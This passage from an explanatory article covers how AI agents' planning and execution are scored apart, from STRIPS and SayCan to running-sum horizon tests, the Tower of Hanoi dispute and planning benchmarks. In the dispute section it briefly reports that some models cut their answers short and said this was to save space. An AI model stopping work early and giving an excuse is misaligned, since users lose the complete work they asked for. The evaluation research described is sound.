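# Measuring planning and execution separately in AI agents

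## What planning and execution are, and why they are scored apart

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by acting in a loop. It observes its surroundings (a web page, a file, another program's reply), chooses an action, carries it out, and observes the result before choosing again. The loop ends when the agent declares the task complete or runs out of time or steps.

Each turn of this loop requires two abilities. *Planning* means deciding which steps to take and in what order, including the choice of the next action. *Execution* means carrying out a step once the agent has chosen it, for example by producing the right text, command or click. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define the terms in nearly the same way in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other, and evaluators have developed ways to score the two separately.

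Many agents act through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to outside software. Each call contains a tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool needs, such as a date. An agent that operates a computer through the screen has to turn an intended action such as "press Save" into the right element or coordinates, which researchers call *grounding*. *Verification* means checking whether an action had its intended effect and whether the task is complete. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, notes that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so the harness matters to any score.

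A *trajectory* is the full record of one run. Anthropic includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in it. The most common score, *end-to-end success*, is the share of tasks whose final result passes a check, so it leaves out nearly all of the trajectory.

### One meeting, two failures

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a meeting with the auditors to Thursday at 15:00. The meeting is currently on Tuesday at 10:00. The agent has four tools, which search for, create, update and delete calendar events. A sound plan is to find the event, update its start time, then read the calendar to confirm the change. The check at the end passes only if the calendar holds exactly one meeting with the auditors and it starts on Thursday at 15:00.

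In one run the agent finds the event but then chooses the wrong step, calling the tool that creates events. It performs that step correctly, entering the right title and guests, Thursday and 15:00. But the Tuesday meeting is still there, and the auditors now have two invitations.

In another run the agent chooses the right step but performs it badly. It finds the event and picks the update tool, then writes 13:00 as the start time, although it noted the time as 15:00 one line earlier.

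Both runs score zero. The agent didn't read the calendar back in either run. Doing so would have exposed the duplicate in one and the wrong hour in the other, and might have prevented both failures. An evaluator looking for the single cause of a failure will often find both a bad action and a missing check.

### Where the distinction comes from

Classical AI planning separated the plan from its performance early on. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements, such as the location of the robot and of each box. Each operator has a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. To push a box from *m* to *n*, the robot and the box must both be at *m*. The operator deletes the statements that they are at *m* and adds statements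 that they are at *n*. STRIPS searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the initial set of statements to one from which it can prove the goal. In a footnote, Fikes and Nilsson distinguish each operator from its "action routine", the program that moves the robot.

Such a plan can be run as written if every action has exactly its listed effects and nothing else in the world changes. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that most earlier work on problem solving dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where that assumption is safe. Their robot, Shakey, moved through real rooms and often ended up in a state the planner had not predicted.

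The group therefore wrote a second program, PLANEX1, to supervise the plan. Fikes (1971) described it in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*. For every point in the plan, PLANEX1 computes the smallest set of statements that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before each action, it tests these sets, starting from the end of the plan. If the final set holds, the task is complete. If an earlier set holds, the robot performs the action that follows it, and if none holds, STRIPS looks for a new plan. Fikes traced an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a faulty map. The robot bumps into a box missing from the map and tries the same step again. It then skips a push because two of the boxes turn out to be adjacent already, and it replans when it finds a door closed.

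Psychologists reached a similar division by studying people. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, such as when a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the familiar route home. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, separates slips from mistakes by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory was at fault. If they did but still missed the goal, the plan was probably inadequate and the error is a mistake. For example, a physician makes a slip by writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, and a mistake by using the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems. The US Institute of Medicine later described slips as errors of execution and mistakes as errors of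 planning, according to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a comparison of definitions of medical error.

In these terms, the duplicate meeting is a mistake and the 13:00 entry is a slip. But the second label depends on what the agent intended. If it had misread the request and meant to enter 13:00, the same tool call would be a mistake. Norman faced the same difficulty with people, and tried to have each incident recorded right away, including what the person had been thinking. The nearest equivalent for an agent is whatever it wrote before acting, here the note with 15:00 in it, but that text may not reflect what produced the action.

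Some of Norman's slips arise before execution, while the person is still forming the intention, typically because they misread the situation. In one experimental text editor, a user who typed "edit" into a manuscript while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole document. An agent that types into a window it wrongly treats as active fails similarly, and it is hard to say whether to lower its planning score or its execution score.

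### SayCan's two figures

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) brought the division into the evaluation of systems built on language models. Its system, SayCan, controls a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen and chooses from a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, a language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, and a learned value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at it from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product. This repeats until "done" has the highest product.

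Three human raters judged each test. A plan counted as a success if two of them agreed that the chosen skills could achieve the instruction, whether or not the robot managed to perform them. What Ahn and colleagues call "execution success" required two raters to agree, after watching the robot, that it had done the task. That is success on the whole task, so it also includes failures of planning. A rate for execution alone follows by division, if one assumes that no task succeeded on a bad plan:

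P(task succeeds) = P(plan is sound) × P(task succeeds, given a sound plan)

The last column below applies this formula to the published figures.

| Test | Plan success | Whole-task success | Whole-task success given a sound plan (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM as language model, mock kitchen, 101 tasks | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| PaLM, real kitchen, 101 tasks | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| FLAN as language model, 101 tasks | 70% | 61% | 87% |
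| Drawer tasks, 21 instructions | 100% | 33% | 33% |

The robot had learned its skills in the mock kitchen. In the real one, plan success fell by 3 percentage points and whole-task success by 14, so most of the added failures came from handling objects. The pattern is clearest for the 15 instructions that spelled out what to do in plain, structured language. On those, plan success stayed at 93% in both kitchens, while whole-task success fell from 87% to 47%.

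The separation is incomplete because the value functions, which come from the robot's physical skills, also help choose each step. When Ahn and colleagues removed the value functions, plan success in the mock kitchen dropped from 84% to 67%. A system that misjudges what its body can do will plan worse, which will lower its plan score.

### What separate scores are for

The most obvious use of separate scores is diagnosing failures. End-to-end success alone can't distinguish the two calendar failures, so whoever has to explain them must guess. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have guessed wrong, mistaking execution failures on long tasks for an inability to reason or plan. Longer tasks are harder to diagnose because a failed run of three hundred tool calls has many more places to look for the error than a run of three. In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that a single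 pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks require more steps.

Diagnosis matters because planning and execution errors have different remedies. A developer might prevent the duplicate meeting with clearer instructions on when to update an event and when to create one, or by training on examples of that choice. Neither would do much for the agent that wrote 13:00. A better remedy for that error may be a harness that compares the time in the tool call with the time in the request and stops the call if they disagree. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* applies the same logic to people who use computers. It classifies their slips and uses the classes to derive some ways to make slips rarer. Where developers train the planner and the executor as separate models, the scores also indicate which model needs work.

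Separate tests can also be cheaper and easier to repeat. A grader can judge a written plan for the auditors' meeting without a live calendar, and an execution test can give every model the same plan and starting calendar. Ahn and colleagues reported only plan success for two simplified variants of SayCan, a comparison that does not in principle require the robot to pick anything up. The savings and the reduction in noise will vary by test. Some noise remains because a model's outputs differ from run to run, which is why Anthropic runs several trials of each task.

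Separate scores also help predict how much improving one part would raise whole-task success. SayCan's results provide a small check. With FLAN as the language model, the robot completed about 87% of the tasks for which it had a sound plan. If that rate held, raising plan success to PaLM's 84% should have increased whole-task success to about 73%, and the measured figure was 74%. On the drawer tasks, planning was already perfect, so a better language model could not have improved the result, but flawless handling of the drawers could have added 67 percentage points.

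The forecast assumes that the additional sound plans are no harder to carry out than the old ones, which will often be false. On SayCan's single-skill instructions in the mock kitchen, every sound plan led to a completed task. On its long instructions, plan success was 73% and whole-task success was 47%, so about 64% of the sound plans led to a completed task. If a better planner mostly added sound plans for longer tasks, whole-task success would therefore rise less than the formula predicts.

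### Where planning ends depends on the level of description

All of these scores depend on separating the choice of a step from carrying it out, but where one ends and the other begins depends on how finely the task is described. To a planner, "open the calendar" is one step. The executor may have to choose between a desktop program and a browser tab, find the icon, dismiss a login window and wait for the page to load. Each of these involves deciding what to do next, so each is also planning.

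Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, point out that a primitive action at one level may be a complex task at the level below. "Take the train" becomes buying a ticket, finding the platform, waiting, finding the right car and finding the seat. Their larger example is the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars a year. Its top-level plan has six steps (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver), never changes, and is easy to write by hand. The difficulty lies in turning a step like "store" into concrete operations while ships arrive, cars get damaged and storage areas fill up. Scoring only the six-step plan would miss this harder part of the planning.

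Changing the level at which a step is defined can swap the labels on the two calendar runs. If "get the meeting onto Thursday at 15:00" counts as a single step, the agent that left a duplicate chose the right step but carried it out clumsily, so its failure is one of execution. At a lower level, where "set the start time to 13:00" is the step, the agent that set that time performed the step exactly but was wrong to choose it, so its failure is one of planning.

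Evaluators need to decide where planning ends and execution begins before they score. A natural place to draw the line is where one part of the system passes control to another. In SayCan, that is the list of skills, so choosing "pick up the sponge" is planning and moving the arm is execution. For an agent with calendar tools, choosing the tool can count as planning and filling in its arguments as execution. For an agent that works through the screen, choosing an action can count as planning, and grounding it (finding where on the screen to perform it) as execution. Planning scores from two tests are comparable only if both tests draw the line at the same level.

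## Testing execution alone by giving the model the plan

One way to separate execution from planning is to write the plan in advance and give it to the model. Any later failure should then be a failure of execution. Sinha and colleagues built such a test, and a lot of later work responds to it. Each step in the test is so easy that nearly every model can do it once, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from the number of steps.

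### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words an integer from −99 to 99. At each turn, the evaluator supplies one or more of these words. The model looks up their values, adds them to its running total and reports the new total. The words serve as the plan, so the model doesn't have to decide which values to look up. The dictionary removes the need for outside knowledge.

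The published prompt includes the entries *alarm* (88), *coach* (−31) and *doubt* (−64). Suppose the evaluator supplies them one per turn and the model makes an arithmetic error on the second.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Update correct? | Error-free so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | yes | yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 47 | no | no |
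| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | yes | no |

At turn 3 the model's total is wrong, but the update is right, since 47 − 64 = −17. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model makes a given update correctly, whatever total it started from, so turn 3 counts as a success. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs without any mistake up to a given step, so this run counts as a failure from turn 2 onward. *Horizon length* is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen threshold *s*, usually 50%.

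### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The probability of *H* correct steps in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. Setting this equal to the threshold gives the horizon length:

p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For *s* = 0.5, the horizon is about 7 steps at *p* = 0.9, 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps at *p* = 0.999. If the model must succeed 80% of the time (*s* = 0.8), the horizon at *p* = 0.99 falls to about 22 steps.

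When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows a task ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy makes that cut, but it raises the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points. Returns that seem to diminish on short tasks may therefore be large on long ones, which is what the paper's title refers to.

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only to build intuition, and later measurements contradict them in both directions. *h1* (2025) chained grade-school maths problems together and tested a model that solved 82.8% of them individually. If its errors had been independent, the model would have solved 56.8% of the three-problem chains, but it solved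 only 20.1%.

Self-correction has the opposite effect. In the agent runs that *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined, agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in failed ones. An agent that mistakenly enters 13:00 for a meeting can read the calendar back and fix the time, but the formula would still count that run as a failure.

### What goes wrong over many turns

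Sinha and colleagues ran the test on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave the models one word per turn and required an answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

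If step accuracy were constant, a horizon of 15 would correspond to an accuracy of about 95.5%, well short of near-perfect, but measured turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task didn't require extra knowledge or a search for a plan.

Models could look up values or add pairs of integers almost perfectly over long runs when that was all they had to do. When they received the integers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each value, which suggests that models struggle to maintain the total while doing something else.

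The decline over time might have occurred because the growing conversation made the task harder or because the model's earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation before asking for the next answer. If they corrected every earlier answer, any remaining loss at turn 100 had to come from the conversation's length. They then inserted wrong answers at rates they chose, and accuracy at turn 100 fell as the rate rose. They called this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*.

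Increasing model size solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was corrected, but they still got worse when it contained errors. A possible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a wrong sum becomes more likely after a column of wrong sums.

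Other experiments have found similar effects. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five, and more than three quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already shown. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether any additional text would lower performance as much. Adding a small coding model's own failed program to the context lowered performance by 6.1 percentage points, while adding a comparable amount of code from solved examples of other tasks did not lower it.

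It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters to working agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had occurred in roughly 20% of those from GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% from WebShop (online shopping) and 48% from ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. One label they searched for was "inefficient plan", so another reader might well count some of these cases as planning failures.

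There is also a difference between a conversation and a calendar. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original evidence comes from edited histories with no environment behind them. Deleting the record of a duplicate invitation doesn't withdraw the invitation, and an agent with a clean record may no longer know that there is something to undo. The paper's title gives its answer to whether cleaning helps in that situation. (Researchers also edit histories to find the cause of a failed run, which is a separate use.)

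### Reasoning models

Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 showed no self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue the pattern in its context, and the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began without it. The reasoning texts they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

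This fix doesn't work on every task. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave reasoning models a faulty draft solution to each problem and kept only the cases where the model explicitly and correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without one. Perhaps a model can ignore old totals in a running sum more easily than a wrong solution to the problem it is working on.

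Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could do in a single turn. They supplied all the words at once and searched for the longest list that the model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the constant step accuracy that each result implies under the horizon formula.

| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
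|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A model that completes 2,176 steps is less than 0.2 percentage points more accurate per step than one that completes 120. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six steps. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of 2025.

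*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) later tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on computing MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 32-character code by mixing four large numbers over 64 rounds. Outside tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the prescribed order and copy the four numbers from one call to the next. The whole procedure takes 196 calls, and one wrong digit makes the final code wrong.

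On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. If each call were 99% accurate, the expected success rate would be 14%. But another 71 runs produced no code, because the model looped or stopped early or the run was an abandoned trial from development. Counting all of these as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20% and the implied accuracy per call from about 99.8% to 99.2%, and a fair figure for each lies between the two values.

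Success collapsed when the harness stopped passing the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Moving the same text into the model's ordinary messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This counts somewhat against the idea that discarding old reasoning protects a model from its mistakes. In the running sum, the history contains everything the next step requires even without the old reasoning, whereas MD5 may rely more heavily on what the model wrote while working.

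The failures also followed a pattern. Pai and Xian found seven long runs that jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none succeeded. Skipping eight rounds is a departure from the plan rather than a badly performed step. Even when the evaluator supplies the order of the calls, the model must keep track of where it is in that order.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The running sum was partly a response to a controversy that began in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

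The models had to write out every move. They handled small stacks well, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon approached zero. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They found the same result in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers must change places along a row by sliding and jumping.

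Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning. They found it surprising because following an algorithm should take much less work than finding it. Sinha and colleagues argued that the models made many correct moves before going wrong, which suggests that they could follow the procedure but not sustain it over many steps. The two groups disagree largely about whether failing to carry out a long procedure counts as failing to reason.

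Compounding errors alone could produce much of the collapse. On the eight-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If half the runs had failed by then and the error rate per move stayed constant, only about 1% of runs would finish all 255 moves. A constant rate doesn't explain everything, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

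Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected to the design of the tests. A move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models had also cut their answers short and written that this was to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

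A more damaging objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing when they didn't solve these versions.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion, noting that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. On Hanoi, they replied that the first wrong move came long before any token limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well below the limit and attributes it to models stopping early, but stopping early cannot explain an illegal or mistaken 40th move.

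In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether limits on output length explained the models' failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so the output limit explained at most part of the Hanoi result. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This showed that the impossible puzzles had made the models look worse than they were, and that the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty.

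If supplying the algorithm doesn't help, then finding it was probably not what held the models back. They may well have known it already, as the programs they wrote for Lawsen suggest. But writing a program doesn't prove that a model can carry it out by hand. The remaining errors are also not necessarily execution errors, because the model still has to apply the algorithm to the current position to decide which disk goes where, and choosing the next action is planning.

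Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, measured this remaining part. They gave the model the best strategy for each puzzle and required it to write both its move and the resulting position, so they could separate errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the board. In Checker Jumping, most of the errors by OpenAI's o4-mini were in updating the board, often by losing one checker from a long row of the same colour. In the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the dispute, most of its errors were in choosing the move. At least for this model, the Tower of Hanoi therefore mainly tested the choice of action, even with the strategy in the prompt. The running sum avoids this problem because the evaluator names every word.

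### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) used a different harness to get a weaker model far past the point of collapse. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves. The harness assigned each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the new position.

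The strategy left the model little to decide. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the model had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk where it was.

For every move, the harness repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. Suppose a single call is right with probability *p*, greater than one half, and in the worst case all wrong votes go to the same rival. With a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

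1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

At *p* = 0.999, making one call per move would give an even chance of reaching about move 693 without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion per move, or roughly one in a thousand over the whole puzzle. The harness also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong and made it more likely that several votes would share an error. The run finished without a mistake.

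When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn of the running-sum task, the model lasted only slightly longer. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but the separate calls probably helped Meyerson and colleagues. Each call included only the agreed position, so the model had no earlier mistakes to imitate.

The method also requires errors to differ from one call to the next, and they mostly did. In two independent runs over 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. However, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had misread which end of a list represented the top of a peg.

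This weakness caused failures on a harder puzzle, Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé used a separate call for each move, with voting, and found a few positions where o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. In those positions, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers on each side but 16% of those with 12. When Pushkin and Abbé had it predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions and combined the predictions, it solved 56% with 12 checkers and 76% with 13. Single-move calls evidently leave out some useful context.

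Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights", such as finding a strategy, from execution. They supplied the insight themselves and decided in advance what counted as one step. Their run is strong evidence that a harness can make execution of a known procedure extremely reliable, provided that each step is easy and the errors are not too similar. It does not show how an agent would find such a procedure or break an unfamiliar task into such small steps.

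### When more than one plan would work

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their test is artificial, and regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real agents choose among many possible actions, and the number and difficulty of the steps depend on the plan. Task accuracy also doesn't count the model's later repair of a mistake.

Another weakness of the single-turn version is that a model could in theory add the numbers in parallel instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues therefore added a version in which the model multiplies a chain of small matrices, which is probably harder to do in parallel. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and they again did much better with it.

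The running sum also has only one valid plan. A model that uses other words will almost certainly get the wrong total, so any departure from the plan counts as an error. Most tasks have several valid plans. To move the auditors' meeting, an agent could delete the Tuesday event and create a new one on Thursday at 15:00, and the calendar would pass the final check. If the evaluator had supplied a plan to find and update the event, and scored each step against it, they would record an execution failure even though the agent did what the user asked. Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves, sometimes for good reason, so a mismatch between plan and action is weak evidence of bad execution unless the evaluator also checks whether the new approach would have worked.

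## Testing planning alone without carrying out the plan

The opposite approach is to score the model's plan without running it. Poor execution can't lower the score, but there is no final result to check, so researchers have mainly used three other ways to tell a good plan from a bad one.

| Method | What the model receives | What the model returns | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal checker | Exact rules for every action, a starting state and a goal | A complete list of actions | A program applies the actions on paper and tests whether they reach the goal |
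| Grading against requirements | A request, plus information or descriptions of tools | A plan in words, often with a list of tool calls | Scripts or another model look for unmet requirements and errors |
| Next-action prediction | A request and the record of a run up to some point | The next action, or the next few | A judge, or a comparison with a recorded action |

### Checking a plan against formal rules

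*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by its possible states, the available actions, a function that gives the state each action leads to, the initial state and the goal states. A program with exact definitions of all five can decide whether a plan reaches the goal.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses such a program to test language models. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. The prompt describes the actions and when each is possible, shows one solved example, and gives a new starting arrangement and goal. The model writes one action per line, and a parser translates the lines into a formal notation. The checker then goes through the actions in order, updating the state after each one. It rejects the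 plan if an action's precondition doesn't hold or if the final state doesn't meet the goal.

In one published problem, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The reference plan takes four actions: unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, stack it on red. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table first, which made six. The checker accepted the longer plan, because every action was possible and the goal held at the end. A formal checker therefore has no trouble with multiple valid plans. (PlanBench has a separate task that requires the cheapest plan, and the six-step answer would fail it.)

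GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems. By September 2024, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview had reached 97.8%, as Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* But o1-preview solved only 52.8% of the same problems when misleading words replaced the names of the actions and relations. It solved 23.6% of a set of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and recognised 27% of impossible problems as impossible.

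Results from later models contradicted the conclusion that language models can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while some of the new ones have hundreds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, GPT-5 solved 205, and the best conventional planning program solved 234 within its 30-minute limit per problem. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 dropped to 152.

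Renaming the terms in a planning problem leaves the problem itself unchanged, so it shouldn't affect a model's score on a pure test of planning. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld and saw one model's success fall from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold, but it never refused to answer. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which copes well with renaming, still used far more reasoning on renamed problems than on the originals.

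Even a formal check measures more than planning, because the model also has to understand the description and write out the plan without errors. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, and a single wrong block would have given it the same score as a model that couldn't plan at all. PlanBench also counts an answer as wrong if the parser can't find a plan in it. As Aghzal and colleagues point out, in PlanBench's problems the model knows the complete state and every action has one certain outcome. Most websites meet neither condition.

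### Checking a plan against a list of requirements

Few everyday tasks come with a complete set of formal rules, so *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses scripts to check an itinerary against particular requirements. A user asks for a trip of three, five or seven days within a budget, sometimes with other conditions such as a type of cuisine or no flights. Eight further checks cover common sense, such as whether each day's activities are in the city where the traveller is and whether the plan repeats a restaurant. An itinerary passes only if it meets every requirement.

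This standard is harsh because even the simplest requests involve nine requirements (the budget and the eight common-sense checks). If a model met each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all nine on only 39% of requests. Xie and colleagues therefore also report the share of individual requirements that each model met.

In the full version of the test, the agent first has to collect information about flights, hotels and restaurants with search tools. GPT-4 passed 0.6% of the tasks, but many failures had little to do with the itinerary, since agents also entered wrong arguments and got stuck in loops. The *sole-planning* mode removes this stage by putting the necessary information in the prompt, so the model only has to write the itinerary. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (2024) used this mode to exclude the effect of tool use, and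 *IMAGINE* (2025) used it to compare newer models such as DeepSeek-R1. The mode also removes some planning, because deciding what to look up is a planning decision.

TravelPlanner also allows multiple valid plans, because any itinerary that passes its scripts counts. The human-written reference plans mainly ensure that each request has a solution, but Xie and colleagues also reset each budget based on the reference plan's cost, partly to reduce the number of itineraries that would pass. The scripts can reject a reasonable plan. For example, an itinerary that repeats a restaurant fails even if the traveller would be happy to eat there twice.

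### The Agent Planning Benchmark

A script can check only the requirements that the evaluator has listed in advance in a form a program can test. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge so that it can cover more varied tasks. Its 4,209 cases span 22 domains, from software development to event planning, and some include images or video. The tasks come from five existing datasets and from real use of an online agent platform. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to lengthen many of the tasks and add tools, then reviewed the results.

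| Setting | Cases | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1,109 | Write the full plan and every tool call before seeing any results |
| Next step | 900 | Read part of a trajectory and give the next one, two or three actions |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Plan with 2 to 10 plausible but useless tools added to the list |
| Broken tool | 300 | Choose the next action after a necessary tool returns an error |
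| Unsolvable | 400 | Recognise that the task is impossible and decline it |

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the request, the available tools, a reference solution and the tested model's answer. It marks the answer as correct or incorrect, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and notes which of six types of error it contains:

- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping too early, or leaving out part of the task
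- violating a constraint
- faulty logic, such as using a result before any step has produced it
- misusing a tool
- hallucination, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist

An answer can contain several types at once. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, and the table below shows six of them. The last two columns cover 300 tasks given to every model in both settings.

| Model | Whole plan, all cases | Next step, all cases | Whole plan, same 300 tasks | Next step, same 300 tasks |
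|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% | 31.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 27.7% | 73.7% |

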